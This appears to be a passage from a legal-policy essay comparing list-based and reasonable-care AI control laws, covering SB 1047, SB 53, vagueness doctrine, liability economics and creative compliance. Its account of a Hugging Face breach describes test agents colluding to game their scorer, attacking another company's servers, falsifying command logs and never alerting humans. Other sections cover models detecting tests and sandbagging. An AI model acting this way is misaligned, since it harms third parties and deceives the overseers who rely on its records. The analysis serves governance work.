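In a letter to Scott Wiener, the senator behind the bill, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained more specifically that there were no standard measures of AI safety, so neither companies nor auditors would know what to check. The draft at the time also required developers to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury. The firm accepted that perjury has to be wilful, but thought officers would still be making risky judgement calls. It predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every danger they could think of,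 which would make the certificates less informative. The final bill kept a signed statement but dropped the reference to perjury.

Some of the complaints about vagueness were about the bill's numbers. The R Street Institute coalition's main example of ambiguity was a provision that looked like a rule, the $100 million threshold for training costs, which depended on the "average market price" of cloud computing. The coalition reasonably doubted that anyone could calculate an average, because large customers negotiate private discounts.

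Defenders of the bill replied that reasonable care is one of the most common standards in law, and that negligence law already applies it to almost everyone. Andreessen Horowitz answered that software companies usually deal with customers under contracts, and that those contracts often prevent negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the bill would have created new liability. Both sides seem to be right, since the standard was familiar but its use here was partly new.

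Wiener also argued that companies understood the requirements better than they admitted. OpenAI opposed the bill, but his office said in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that the company's letter did not criticise any provision. He took this as a sign that OpenAI thought it was workable to test models before release and to be able to shut them down. This is some evidence that the basic duties were clear, though a company may have many reasons for not criticising a provision in a letter.

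Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His veto message did not mention "reasonable care", the standard that had been criticised as vague (Newsom 2024). He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted a law with more evidence behind it. In 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared.

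Newsom signed a different law, SB 53, in September 2025. It relies mainly on disclosure, requiring large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it imposes no general duty of reasonable care. A developer can fairly easily tell whether it has published a framework, so SB 53 is clearer in advance than SB 1047 was. It is also less demanding, because a company can describe its precautions accurately even when they are poor.

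### What uncertainty does to careful firms

*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) showed that vague laws can make companies too careless as well as too cautious. In its model, a firm must choose how much care to take before it knows how much a court will require.

Under this uncertainty, a careless firm may escape liability, which weakens its reason to take care. But extra care also reduces the chance that a firm will have to pay anything, so it may buy precautions that cost more than the harm they avoid.

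The shut-off example can produce both results. Suppose the developer could add overnight monitoring for another $1.1 million a year, which would reduce the chance of the $500 million loss from 0.4% to 0.2%. The monitoring would avoid only $1 million of expected loss, so society does best with the shut-off alone. The table gives the developer's yearly cost for precautions and expected damages combined, in millions of dollars.

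| Precautions | Strict liability | Clear duty to have a shut-off | Unclear duty, demanding courts | Unclear duty, lenient courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.75 | 2.00 |
| Shut-off | 4.00 | 2.00 | 3.40 | 2.40 |
| Shut-off and monitoring | 4.10 | 3.10 | 3.20 | 3.15 |

With demanding courts, the developer expects to lose 95% of cases if it takes no precautions, 70% if it has the shut-off, and 10% if it has both the shut-off and the monitoring. The monitoring is worth buying because it cuts expected damages by $1.3 million. With lenient courts, the chances of losing are 40%, 20% and 5%, perhaps because victims struggle to prove what went wrong, and the developer does best by taking no precautions. Under either strict liability or the clear duty, it chooses the shut-off alone.

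Calfee and Craswell found that courts' errors in opposite directions need not cancel out, even when courts are equally likely to require too much care or too little. Firms are most likely to take too little care when the best precautions would bring the risk of an accident close to zero. This might be true of many ordinary agents. But if the possible loss is large enough, the expected loss can remain high even with the best precautions, which pushes firms towards too much caution. Companies that particularly fear a ruinous judgment will be even more cautious.

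The effect of uncertainty also depends on how courts calculate damages. If a careless firm pays only for the additional harm its carelessness caused, it no longer has a reason to take too much care, and uncertainty leads it only to take too little. After a disaster, though, a court can't easily tell how much of the harm the missing shut-off caused, so it may well make the developer pay for all of it.

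Strict liability avoids the argument about care, but it only works if the developer can pay. A start-up with $100 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the shut-off reduces its own expected loss by at most $600,000 a year, and it would rather save the $2 million the shut-off costs. Insurance could help if insurers charged careless companies more. Lawfare reports that some legal scholars doubt this, because cyber insurance, a similar field, does not seem to have improved companies' security much.

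### Who gains from vagueness?

Small developers have reason to dislike Draft B because legal advice costs about the same for small companies as for large ones. If an opinion on reasonable care costs $100,000, that is 10% of revenue for a company earning $1 million and 0.01% for one earning $1 billion. As Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener, big software companies already have large legal staffs, while start-ups must hire outside lawyers.

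SB 1047's thresholds limited this problem, although the firm replied that some young AI companies also spend more than $100 million on training. Draft B would cover even a student with a laptop. Reasonable care depends on the risk, so the student wouldn't need the precautions of a large laboratory, but might have to pay a lawyer to be sure of that.

Large developers may also gain when a law sets a general requirement and no public body explains it. Companies then write documents describing how they comply. Just Security argues that these documents tend to become the working meaning of the law, because courts and regulators have little else to compare a system with. The companies best able to write them then help set the standard for everyone. Some also sit on the groups that draft technical standards, where they have reasons to keep the wording loose.

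This makes it puzzling that big companies often complain about vagueness. Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* offers an explanation. A well-advised firm has already chosen the level of care that suits it best. If the law becomes less certain, a regulator is more likely to disapprove of that choice, and adjusting it slightly recovers little of the loss. Such a firm may prefer a clear rule even if the rule is less favourable. Both accounts could be true. A company may like a vague law while it expects to define the terms itself, then ask for clarity once a regulator or court begins to define them.

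Specific rules do not necessarily protect small firms either. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench established companies, which have the most influence over the drafting. He prefers the general duties that courts have developed over centuries. His argument supports the form of Draft B more than that of Draft A, though he might not welcome Draft B itself, since he is sceptical of new technology statutes in general.

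### When a mistake could mean prison

Courts require criminal laws to be clearer than civil ones because companies can treat an uncertain fine as a business cost, but nobody can treat a prison sentence that way.

In the United States, the Constitution's guarantee of due process makes a criminal law void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so open-ended that police and prosecutors can enforce it arbitrarily. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities. But a criminal law that depends on what is reasonable isn't always void. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Court had rejected a vagueness challenge to criminal antitrust law, which forbids only unreasonable restraints of trade. Justice Holmes observed that people's fates often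 depend on whether they judge a question of degree correctly.

A version of Draft B with only civil penalties would probably survive such a challenge. The Supreme Court said in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that it tolerates more vagueness in economic regulation and civil penalties, partly because businesses can be expected to look up the law before acting. The case concerned a town that required a licence to sell items designed or marketed for use with illegal drugs. The Court added that a law is less likely to be unfairly vague if it punishes only people who acted knowingly.

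The European Union's principle of legal certainty requires laws to be clear enough for people to know their obligations, and it is especially strict about punishment. The principle still allows standards. In the 2008 *Intertanko* case, shipping organisations argued that a directive on punishing pollution caused by "serious negligence" was too uncertain because it did not define the term. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed because national legal systems already used the concept, which the court understood as an obvious breach of a duty of care.

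Suppose Draft B carried a prison term for any failure to take reasonable care. An engineer decides that one monitoring system is enough, the agent escapes, and a jury that knows about the damage decides she should have installed two. Without a mental-state requirement, she could go to prison for a judgement that many of her colleagues would have shared.

If the offence required recklessness, prosecutors would have to show that the developer knew of a substantial risk and ignored it without justification. She might, for example, have learned from a test report that the agent had disabled its shutdown routine, and released it unchanged. Requiring knowledge would narrow the offence further, perhaps to people who knew that an agent was already out of control and kept it running. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act requires recklessness for its 20-year sentence.

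This reduces the unfairness without defining "effective human control". But it also gives managers a reason not to read test reports. A lawmaker could address that by keeping civil penalties for ordinary carelessness, including failing to run or read the tests, and reserving prison for people who understood the danger.

### Does the defence of standards work for agents?

The best argument for Draft B is that developers know far more about their systems than legislators do. A company knows which of its agents can spend money and which can only draft emails, and it may notice a new danger months before any official does. Draft A gives the company no legal reason to act if the danger isn't on the list, while under Draft B ignoring the danger could be a breach.

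Vague duties also work fairly well in other areas of law. A doctor must treat patients as a competent doctor would, and few people think legislatures should list every surgical mistake instead. American courts often decide whether a product's design was defective by asking if a reasonable alternative would have been safer.

When a developer has lost control of an advanced agent, there is much less to compare its conduct with than in medicine or car making. A doctor accused of carelessness can call as witnesses other doctors who have treated the same illness hundreds of times, and a car maker can compare its brakes with those on other cars. In 2024, House Science Committee Democrats told the speaker of the California Assembly that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations SB 1047 depended on were "significantly underdeveloped". The field has learned a lot since then, but the EU's missed deadline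 suggests that turning such knowledge into agreed standards is slow.

One proposal that Lawfare describes would treat an AI system as unreasonable if it injured people more often than the average for everyone, human or AI, doing the same activity. This test might suit an agent that books medical appointments, because thousands of bookings would soon reveal its error rate. But no one could use it to judge whether a laboratory has taken enough care to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

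Having little established practice can also harm the public before a standard develops. Just Security gives the example of the Dutch tax authority, which used a risk-scoring system and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. No published standard set how many false accusations were acceptable or how carefully staff should review them, so nothing outside the agency forced an early correction.

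Courts could still apply a standard reasonably well in some cases, because they don't need a mature profession to recognise that a developer ran no tests, ignored a clear warning or broke its own written promises. SB 1047's factors on investigation and documentation would have directed them to those questions. The case for standards is weakest when a company has run every test anyone had thought of and must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Draft B gives that company almost no guidance in advance, and its competitors may be guessing too.

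Official guidance could help if it came early enough. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to publish annual guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, with the first edition due by 1 January 2027, but penalties could have applied to violations from 1 January 2026. For up to a year, a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent danger to the public could have owed 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train its model, or 30% for a repeat violation, before the state had explained what care it expected. A legislature that wanted to enact Draft B could avoid this by requiring the guidance a year before penalties begin.

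## What would an enforcer have to prove, and when could it act?

Under Draft A, an enforcer has to prove that an agent did something on a list, while under Draft B it has to prove that a developer or operator took too little care. Neither draft specifies when the enforcer may act. If an agent might escape, a rough decision the same afternoon could be more useful than a correct verdict two years later.

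### Two separate timings

Deciding when the state intervenes is separate from deciding when to specify what the law requires. A speed limit is a rule, but police normally enforce it after somebody has driven too fast. A building inspector who rejects a staircase because it isn't "safe" applies a standard before anyone is hurt.

| | Before the agent runs | After something has happened |
|---|---|---|
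| Rule | An agency refuses a licence because the operator can't halt every copy within one minute | A court fines a company because its agent copied itself |
| Standard | An agency refuses a licence because it finds the company's controls inadequate | A court decides that the company took too little care |

Applying a standard through a licence would deal with part of what companies disliked about SB 1047. A company still couldn't tell from the statute whether it met the standard, but it would find out before it risked a penalty. However, it would have to wait for a decision, and the agency would have to examine every applicant instead of only those whose agents cause trouble.

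The United States recently had something close to a standard applied before release, without a statute. In June 2026, the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of some Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls this a de facto licensing scheme. ARI's detailed proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, describes the government's criteria as unspecified, which makes them about as open-ended as a standard can be.

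The state can also step in after a dangerous act but before any harm, as police do when they ticket a speeding driver who has hit nobody. Draft A would allow this if an enforcer found a copied agent before it did any damage. But stopping an unauthorised copy may be harder than stopping a car, because an enforcer who learns of the copy may not know where it is running.

### Why irreversible harm favours acting early

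Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares lawsuits after an accident with safety regulation before one. Two of his considerations usually favour lawsuits. Companies tend to know more than regulators about their own risks, so it makes sense to let them choose their precautions and pay if they choose badly. Lawsuits also cost less to administer, because courts hear only the cases where something went wrong.

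His other two considerations favour regulation. A company may escape being sued, or it may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, like the start-up that would rather save $2 million than install a shut-off. A laboratory with $20 billion in assets would have the same problem if it risked a $500 billion disaster. A bigger fine wouldn't make it more careful, because it couldn't pay that either, and compulsory insurance would help only if an insurer would sell $500 billion of cover.

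This is worse when the harm is irreversible, because damages can't undo a death or retrieve an agent that has spread to machines nobody can identify.

A company could also realistically escape a lawsuit over its agents' actions. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that its systems had been broken into. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until four days later, when credentials it had recovered matched ones Hugging Face knew about. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI on its own, since its records contained the address of an OpenAI server, but a smaller victim with worse records might never have learned whom to sue.

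Shavell thought it often made sense to combine regulation with liability, partly because a company that has met the regulator's minimum still has a reason to do more if it can be sued. For an agent that sorts invoices, liability alone may well be enough, because the losses are modest and the victim knows who ran the agent. The case for early intervention applies to the few systems that could cause more harm than their developers could pay for.

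### Proving an act and proving a capability

An enforcer who intervenes early often has no forbidden act to prove. It has to show what an agent could do.

An enforcer can prove that an agent did something by finding evidence of the event. If an agent copied itself, there should be a second running instance, a bill for the machine and a log of the transfer. Proving that an agent has a capability requires an experiment, and the result depends partly on how the experimenters set it up.

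The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has run such experiments on self-replication. In its controlled settings, success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, which is good evidence of rapid progress. The tests cover the component tasks of replication, such as obtaining computing power or copying a model's weights. A real escape would require an agent to complete a chain of these tasks while people tried to stop it, so the success rate is not the probability that a model would escape.

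An agent's chance of escaping depends on how the tasks combine, including whether it can retry a failed one. Suppose an escape takes five steps, and an agent succeeds at each one 60% of the time. If it gets one attempt at each step, it completes the chain about 8% of the time. If it gets up to three attempts at each step, it completes the chain about 72% of the time. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which real attempts wouldn't be. In court, an expert witness could use the same test score to argue for either figure, depending on whether they thought a failed attempt would raise the alarm.

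The tests also don't show that a model would try to replicate without being asked. That matters little under a ban on the capability but a lot under Draft B, because a developer needs fewer precautions against something its agent never attempts.

Draft A would make this evidence harder to collect because it has no exemption for testing. A laboratory would break the law if it let an agent start a running copy of itself, even in a sealed test of whether the agent can do so.

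One successful test can prove that a model has a capability, but repeated failures can't prove that it lacks one, because better tools or instructions might have produced a success. Poor testing therefore protects the developer if the state must prove that a model can replicate. If the developer must instead prove that its model can't, no number of tests is conclusive, so the agency has to decide how many failures are enough.

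### When a model recognises the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. Some models now write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, and they may act differently as a result.

Suppose testers run an agent 100 times in a situation that tempts it to disable its own monitoring. It recognises the test in 80 runs and leaves the monitoring on in all of them, but it disables the monitoring in four of the other 20. The measured failure rate would be 4%, but the rate outside testing might be nearer 20%. An agency that licenses agents with a measured failure rate below 5% would approve this one.

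Tests of capability have a similar weakness, because a model can do badly on purpose. In 2024, Apollo Research showed that a model would sometimes answer arithmetic questions wrongly when documents it had read implied that its developers would remove the ability if it scored well. Success on a test is still solid evidence that a model has an ability, provided that the testers' records are sound. But a licensing agency would have to rely on failures as evidence that a model lacks an ability, and those are unreliable.

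Testers can try to make their tests more realistic, or look for signs of recognition in a model's reasoning. Neither method gives a court much certainty, because a model might recognise a test without writing that down. Recognising a test also doesn't always lead to good behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face misbehaved mainly because they knew that somebody was marking their work.

### The Hugging Face breach

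Two detailed accounts of the breach appeared on 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's technical report on what had gone wrong. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and it ran them without some of the safeguards it uses for customers so that it could measure their full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the open internet. Some of their tasks happened to be impossible. METR found that about 1,200 agents made contact through a message board improvised inside a shared software service, where they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face,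 mostly to learn how the scoring worked.

OpenAI says that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. METR found that agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none that had tried to.

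### Draft A and the breach

Draft A would probably not cover the attack itself, because breaking into another company's computers isn't on its list. An enforcer would still need to check what the agents did against each of the three banned powers.

OpenAI started the agents, and METR's account of the attack doesn't describe any of them creating a running copy of itself. One agent did pass its notes to another that had the same task and a bigger budget, and the second agent took over much of the first one's work. The second agent was already running when it asked for the notes, so the first hadn't created it, though someone who thinks an agent consists mainly of its memory might still call this replication.

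Self-modification comes closer to a breach. The agents developed ways to interfere with the software that ran their commands, and eventually could make the record show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of such tampering in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. If an agent's "own code" includes the software around its model, this may have breached Draft A. OpenAI could reply that the software belonged to the test environment, not the agent.

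The agents also took over computing power that another company's customer had rented, and used it as a base for the attack. That looks a little like self-funding, but the agents didn't need the stolen computing power to keep running. The models stayed on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI could have stopped all the agents by switching those machines off.

An enforcer might therefore win a case about falsified commands, which METR describes as small-scale experiments, but have no case about the attack. The rule could still have been useful, because the tampering started on 9 July, two days before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's machines. An inspector who had live access to the records and read "own code" broadly would have had a reason to stop the test in time.

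### Draft B and the breach

Draft B doesn't strictly require an enforcer to prove that anyone lost control, because a careless company can keep control by luck. In this case, though, an enforcer would naturally start with loss of control, because it is hard to say that OpenAI had effective control of the agents. OpenAI had the power to stop them, and it stopped the tests once its staff had investigated an alert on 19 July. But by then, more than a week had passed since agents first ran code on Hugging Face's machines, and nobody had known that there was an attack to stop.

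Proving carelessness would take more work, but OpenAI's own chronology supplies much of the evidence.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to a hacking test, and on-call responders advised that they need not stop it |
| 4–5 July | The shared service failed, and staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it |
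| 5–6 July | OpenAI removed shared credentials from new work, blocked the known weakness and reported it to the software's maker |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again, through a weakness nobody had known about |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents and then to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand the significance of the message board.

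OpenAI would have a real defence, because it responded to the first compromise and the agents then used a separate weakness that even the software's maker hadn't found. A court would also have to guard against hindsight bias. An enforcer could answer that OpenAI didn't need to foresee the particular weakness. It knew by 5 July that agents in this kind of test had broken out of their limits, and it restarted the tests two days later.

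The enforcer could also point to a precaution that OpenAI already had. OpenAI offers customers a system in which a second model reviews an agent's risky actions before the agent takes them. When OpenAI later tested this system on records from the incident, it found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had a good reason not to let safeguards block the agents, because it was trying to measure what they could do, but that reason doesn't apply to a reviewer that only alerts a person. If running such a reviewer would have cost little, leaving it out looks careless, though OpenAI could fairly object that its later tests were preliminary and that it ran them after learning what to look for.

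METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response from the investigation, but an enforcer would need to assess both under Draft B. METR's independent evidence mainly concerns what the agents did, which is the issue under Draft A. To prove carelessness, an enforcer would therefore have to rely on OpenAI's account or use legal powers to obtain documents and question staff.

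Even the facts about the agents were expensive to establish. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, mostly to have other AI agents read the material. Those agents made mistakes, and one reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the model had lied but could not rule that out. Some of the attacking agents had also tampered with the record, so a defence lawyer would have several grounds for challenging the evidence.

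The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR could not query the main model in this investigation. A law based on either draft would probably need to provide such access, because otherwise the defendant would control most of the evidence.

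### Would the actual texts apply?

Fox News concludes that the breach probably wouldn't trigger the AI Kill Switch Act, because the bill excludes structured testing. Yet Ted Lieu cited the breach when he argued for the bill, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

Fox News' reading seems the safer one because the U.S. House bill excludes "other structured testing" as well as red-teaming, and it doesn't define that phrase. One could still argue that the agents left the test when they reached Hugging Face's live servers. The bill defines red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws, as testing in a "controlled environment", and those servers were not OpenAI's controlled environment.

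Coverage is a second obstacle. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, and the breach involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. METR estimated that this internal model powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. Even without the testing exclusion, the bill might have covered only about 5% of the agents.

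This mismatch arose because the posted draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Its drafters presumably wanted to avoid a flood of reports about models misbehaving in laboratories, which would also discourage testing. They could keep that benefit by excluding tests only when the effects stay inside the test environment.

The bill's timetable is also a problem. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after determining that an incident had occurred. If the alert of 27 June had counted as an incident, the bill would have given OpenAI 15 days to report it, until 12 July, which was a day after agents first ran code at Hugging Face. The bill asks the Secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to slow or restrict a system when there is evidence of a credible risk, but the company itself would have to notice the risk.

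California's SB 53, which was already in force, has a narrower exclusion. Developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert controls or monitoring, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking of assigned targets, not tampering with its own records, so the exclusion might not apply. But to be reportable, the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a company could argue that small experiments aimed at an automated scorer didn't.

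Anthropic's draft would set the bar much higher, at 50 people or $1 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which relies on Politico's reporting, lists loss of control among the dangers that can count. The known damage at Hugging Face is far below these figures, since Fox News reports that the company found no evidence of changes to its public models or published software.

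The draft's test, however, is about what might happen, not what did. Many other companies use software and models from Hugging Face, which an agent with deep access might have tampered with. The government would have had to persuade a judge that such a disaster was imminent while knowing far less than METR knew in August. If it had succeeded, it would have needed an order against internal use, because an order against release would have had little effect on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

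A licence that a company needs only before release has the same limitation. The attack took place during a test meant to inform later safety decisions. ARI avoids this limitation by counting internal use as deployment.

### Who would judge?

With good logs and an expert to explain them, a judge could decide whether an agent had copied itself, much as judges already decide who sent an email. Deciding whether OpenAI should have stopped its tests on 27 June would be harder, because it would require evidence about how other laboratories respond to such alerts, and few people outside those laboratories could provide it.

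Courts are also slow compared with this breach. OpenAI reports that its agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Anthropic's draft would give an outside evaluator up to 72 hours to report an impending danger, and the Commerce Department would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington. A judge can issue an urgent order in an afternoon, but the reporting period alone is more than five times as long as the agents took.

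Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the official acts first and a court can review the order afterwards. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could still go to a federal appeals court. Under ARI's intermediate proposal, an emergency order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI's proposal seems the better compromise because it allows a quick decision without letting an official keep a poorly supported order in place for long.

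A specialist agency could test models itself if it could hire people with the skills to do so. The European Commission has had enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do it, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers don't need the Commission's permission before releasing a model, so it is not a licensing agency. The AI Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission might have had trouble applying its powers to OpenAI's internal model.

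Auditors are another possibility, and Illinois has made audits part of its frontier AI law, SB 315. ARI would let accredited private firms check whether a company follows its published safety framework, but would always leave it to the government to judge whether the framework is good enough. That division makes sense because the second question is one of policy. With access and patience, an auditor can find that a company promised to review every security alert within a day and didn't, but deciding whether one day is soon enough means setting the standard itself.

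An auditor has a conflict of interest if the company it judges pays it and can replace it the next year. Anthropic's draft would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't affect the evaluators' independence, which is hard to verify. ARI would have the government carry out all the examinations at first, because it thinks no private market for them exists yet. Later, two private examiners would assess each company for each type of risk, one chosen by the company and one assigned by the government.

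Refusing payment doesn't entirely remove the problem. METR took no fee from OpenAI, although it accepted the computing credits. Its investigators acknowledge in the report that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting them in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and the report is unflattering to OpenAI. But an examiner with a legal right of entry wouldn't depend on invitations.

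A right of entry also affects when an enforcer can act. Someone who visits once a year to compare a company's conduct with its framework would probably have missed the whole sequence from May to July. ARI wants a standing team at each developer, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Such a team might have heard about the alert on 27 June. It would then have needed enough technical knowledge to disagree with OpenAI's responders, and the authority to make them stop the test.

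## How easily can each form be evaded?

A company can evade Draft A by changing its conduct until the ban's wording no longer covers it. Draft B is harder to evade this way because a court can consider the whole arrangement. But under Draft B a company may not need to change anything, since it can argue that its existing precautions are reasonable.

### Overlooked gaps and engineered gaps

Some gaps in a law are drafting accidents. For example, Draft A lets an outsider install a copy of an agent at the agent's request. An operator could benefit from this gap without having read the ban, but another might read the ban, notice the gap and pay outsiders to install all its copies. Amending the ban would close the gap, but an operator who went looking for it will probably look for others.

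McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, uses the term "creative compliance" for deliberately following the letter of a law while undermining the policy behind it. She draws on her research into tax and her work with Christopher Whelan on company accounts. Unlike someone who hides cash in a suitcase, a creative complier can show the tax office everything and claim to have obeyed the law. This takes money or expertise, and a willingness to manipulate the law regardless of its purpose.

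One of her examples is the "orphan subsidiary", which well-known British companies used in the 1980s to keep debts out of their accounts. The law made a parent company include its subsidiaries' debts in its accounts. Company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled who sat on its board. To avoid both tests, A would take exactly half the shares and its bank the other half, and each would appoint half the directors. But A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one, so A controlled every decision even though B was not legally its subsidiary.

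Creative compliance also gives a company some protection if the attempt fails. McBarnet points out that an enforcer can't punish the company without first defeating its claim that it obeyed the law, and often nobody contests that claim. If the enforcer wins in court, the company has lost a legal argument, which is much less embarrassing than a fraud conviction.

### What a bright line gives away

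In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), David Weisbach argued that rare transactions become common once a rule taxes them lightly. As Levmore summarises it in *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), a slightly under-inclusive rule becomes grossly under-inclusive.

Suppose that, before Draft A takes effect, agents make 98 of every 100 dangerous copies themselves and outsiders make the other two. A drafter who measured the gap then would find that the ban misses only 2% of these copies, and would think that too small to worry about. But if operators respond by having outsiders make half of the 98, the ban would miss 51%.

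People can use the wording of an amended rule to find a new way around it. McBarnet describes how British financial firms avoided national insurance, a payroll charge, by paying bonuses in shares. The government extended the charge to payments in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. Firms then looked for something that employees could also sell immediately but that wasn't traded on such an exchange, and paid in fine wine.

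People don't always go right up to a legal line. The reveller in Korobkin's noise example can set his stereo to 99 decibels, just under the limit, because he knows how loud it is. But Levmore imagines a driver who faces a limit of 55 miles per hour and a huge penalty at 56, and who isn't sure that the speedometer or the court will get the speed right. That driver may stick to 45. He has less reason to be so cautious if the penalty grows gradually with the speed.

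A developer that stays just under a compute threshold is more like the reveller, since it can count its own operations quite accurately. Draft A's limits mostly concern who performs an act, so the operator has no measurement to get wrong. If an outsider clearly made the copy, the operator can rely on the gap without leaving a margin for error.

Levmore suggests withholding the information people need to plan. A government could announce that a favourable tax rate applies to assets held for some minimum period between three months and five years, and reveal the exact period only after the tax year ends. It would choose the period beforehand, so it couldn't adjust the rule to catch particular people.

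A similar law for agents might require operators to be able to stop every copy within a secret limit of between ten seconds and one minute. A cautious operator would build for ten seconds. But it would be unfair to imprison somebody for missing a limit they couldn't have known, and keeping a number secret wouldn't help with Draft A, whose gaps concern kinds of act. Levmore offers the idea as an experiment. He says that if secrecy would do more harm than good, perhaps people's adaptations to published rules are annoying but not terribly inefficient.

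### Getting around Draft A

The crudest method is to rename the act. An operator could call each additional copy a "new agent" and argue that no agent has copied *itself*. A new label alone shouldn't persuade a court, but an operator could make each new agent just different enough to support the argument, as the firms that paid in wine changed more than the label.

Splitting the act between parties is a bigger problem for the ban on self-funding, which applies only if an agent spends what it obtains on its own operation. If two companies' agents pay each other's hosting bills, neither agent has funded itself, so the ban doesn't apply. Yet their owners may find it no easier to cut off the money than if each agent had paid its own bill.

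An operator can also have a person or another service perform the restricted act. When Britain planned to charge value added tax on heating fuel, some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but kept them in the basement. The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the tax and sold the institutions untaxed hot water. An AI operator could similarly have an employee or contractor start each copy that the agent requests.

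Whether that is evasion depends on what the employee does. If she considers each request and refuses the dangerous ones, a person controls the copying, and the law has achieved its purpose. If she approves 300 requests a day without reading them, the agent is as free as before. Draft A treats the two cases alike because she makes the copy in both.

Finally, a company can move the act abroad. McBarnet mentions that employers in the North Sea oil industry avoided national insurance by transferring British staff to overseas agencies. An AI company could have a foreign affiliate run its agent and sell the results at home. This would work against Draft B too, unless the statute covered foreign companies with domestic customers. The EU AI Act covers foreign providers that sell into the Union, though a company whose staff and servers are elsewhere is harder to investigate.

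### Getting around Draft B

The first three methods should all work less well against Draft B, because a court could look past the paperwork and ask whether the people responsible could still stop the agent. McBarnet thinks creative compliance works particularly well where rules are rigid. She describes how British accounting regulators responded by telling companies to report the substance of their transactions.

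A company can exploit disagreement about what a standard means, most easily by interpreting it in its own favour. This needn't be dishonest, since self-serving bias could lead a developer to sincerely believe that reading 1% of an agent's logs is enough to meet the standard.

A company can commission an opinion to support its interpretation. McBarnet reports that tax and accounting schemes came with opinions from leading barristers. An AI company could ask a law firm and a safety consultant whether its oversight is reasonable, describe the facts as favourably as possible and keep the answer for later use. If one consultant says no, it can try another. A court might give less weight to an opinion obtained this way, but it would first have to learn about the consultants who said no.

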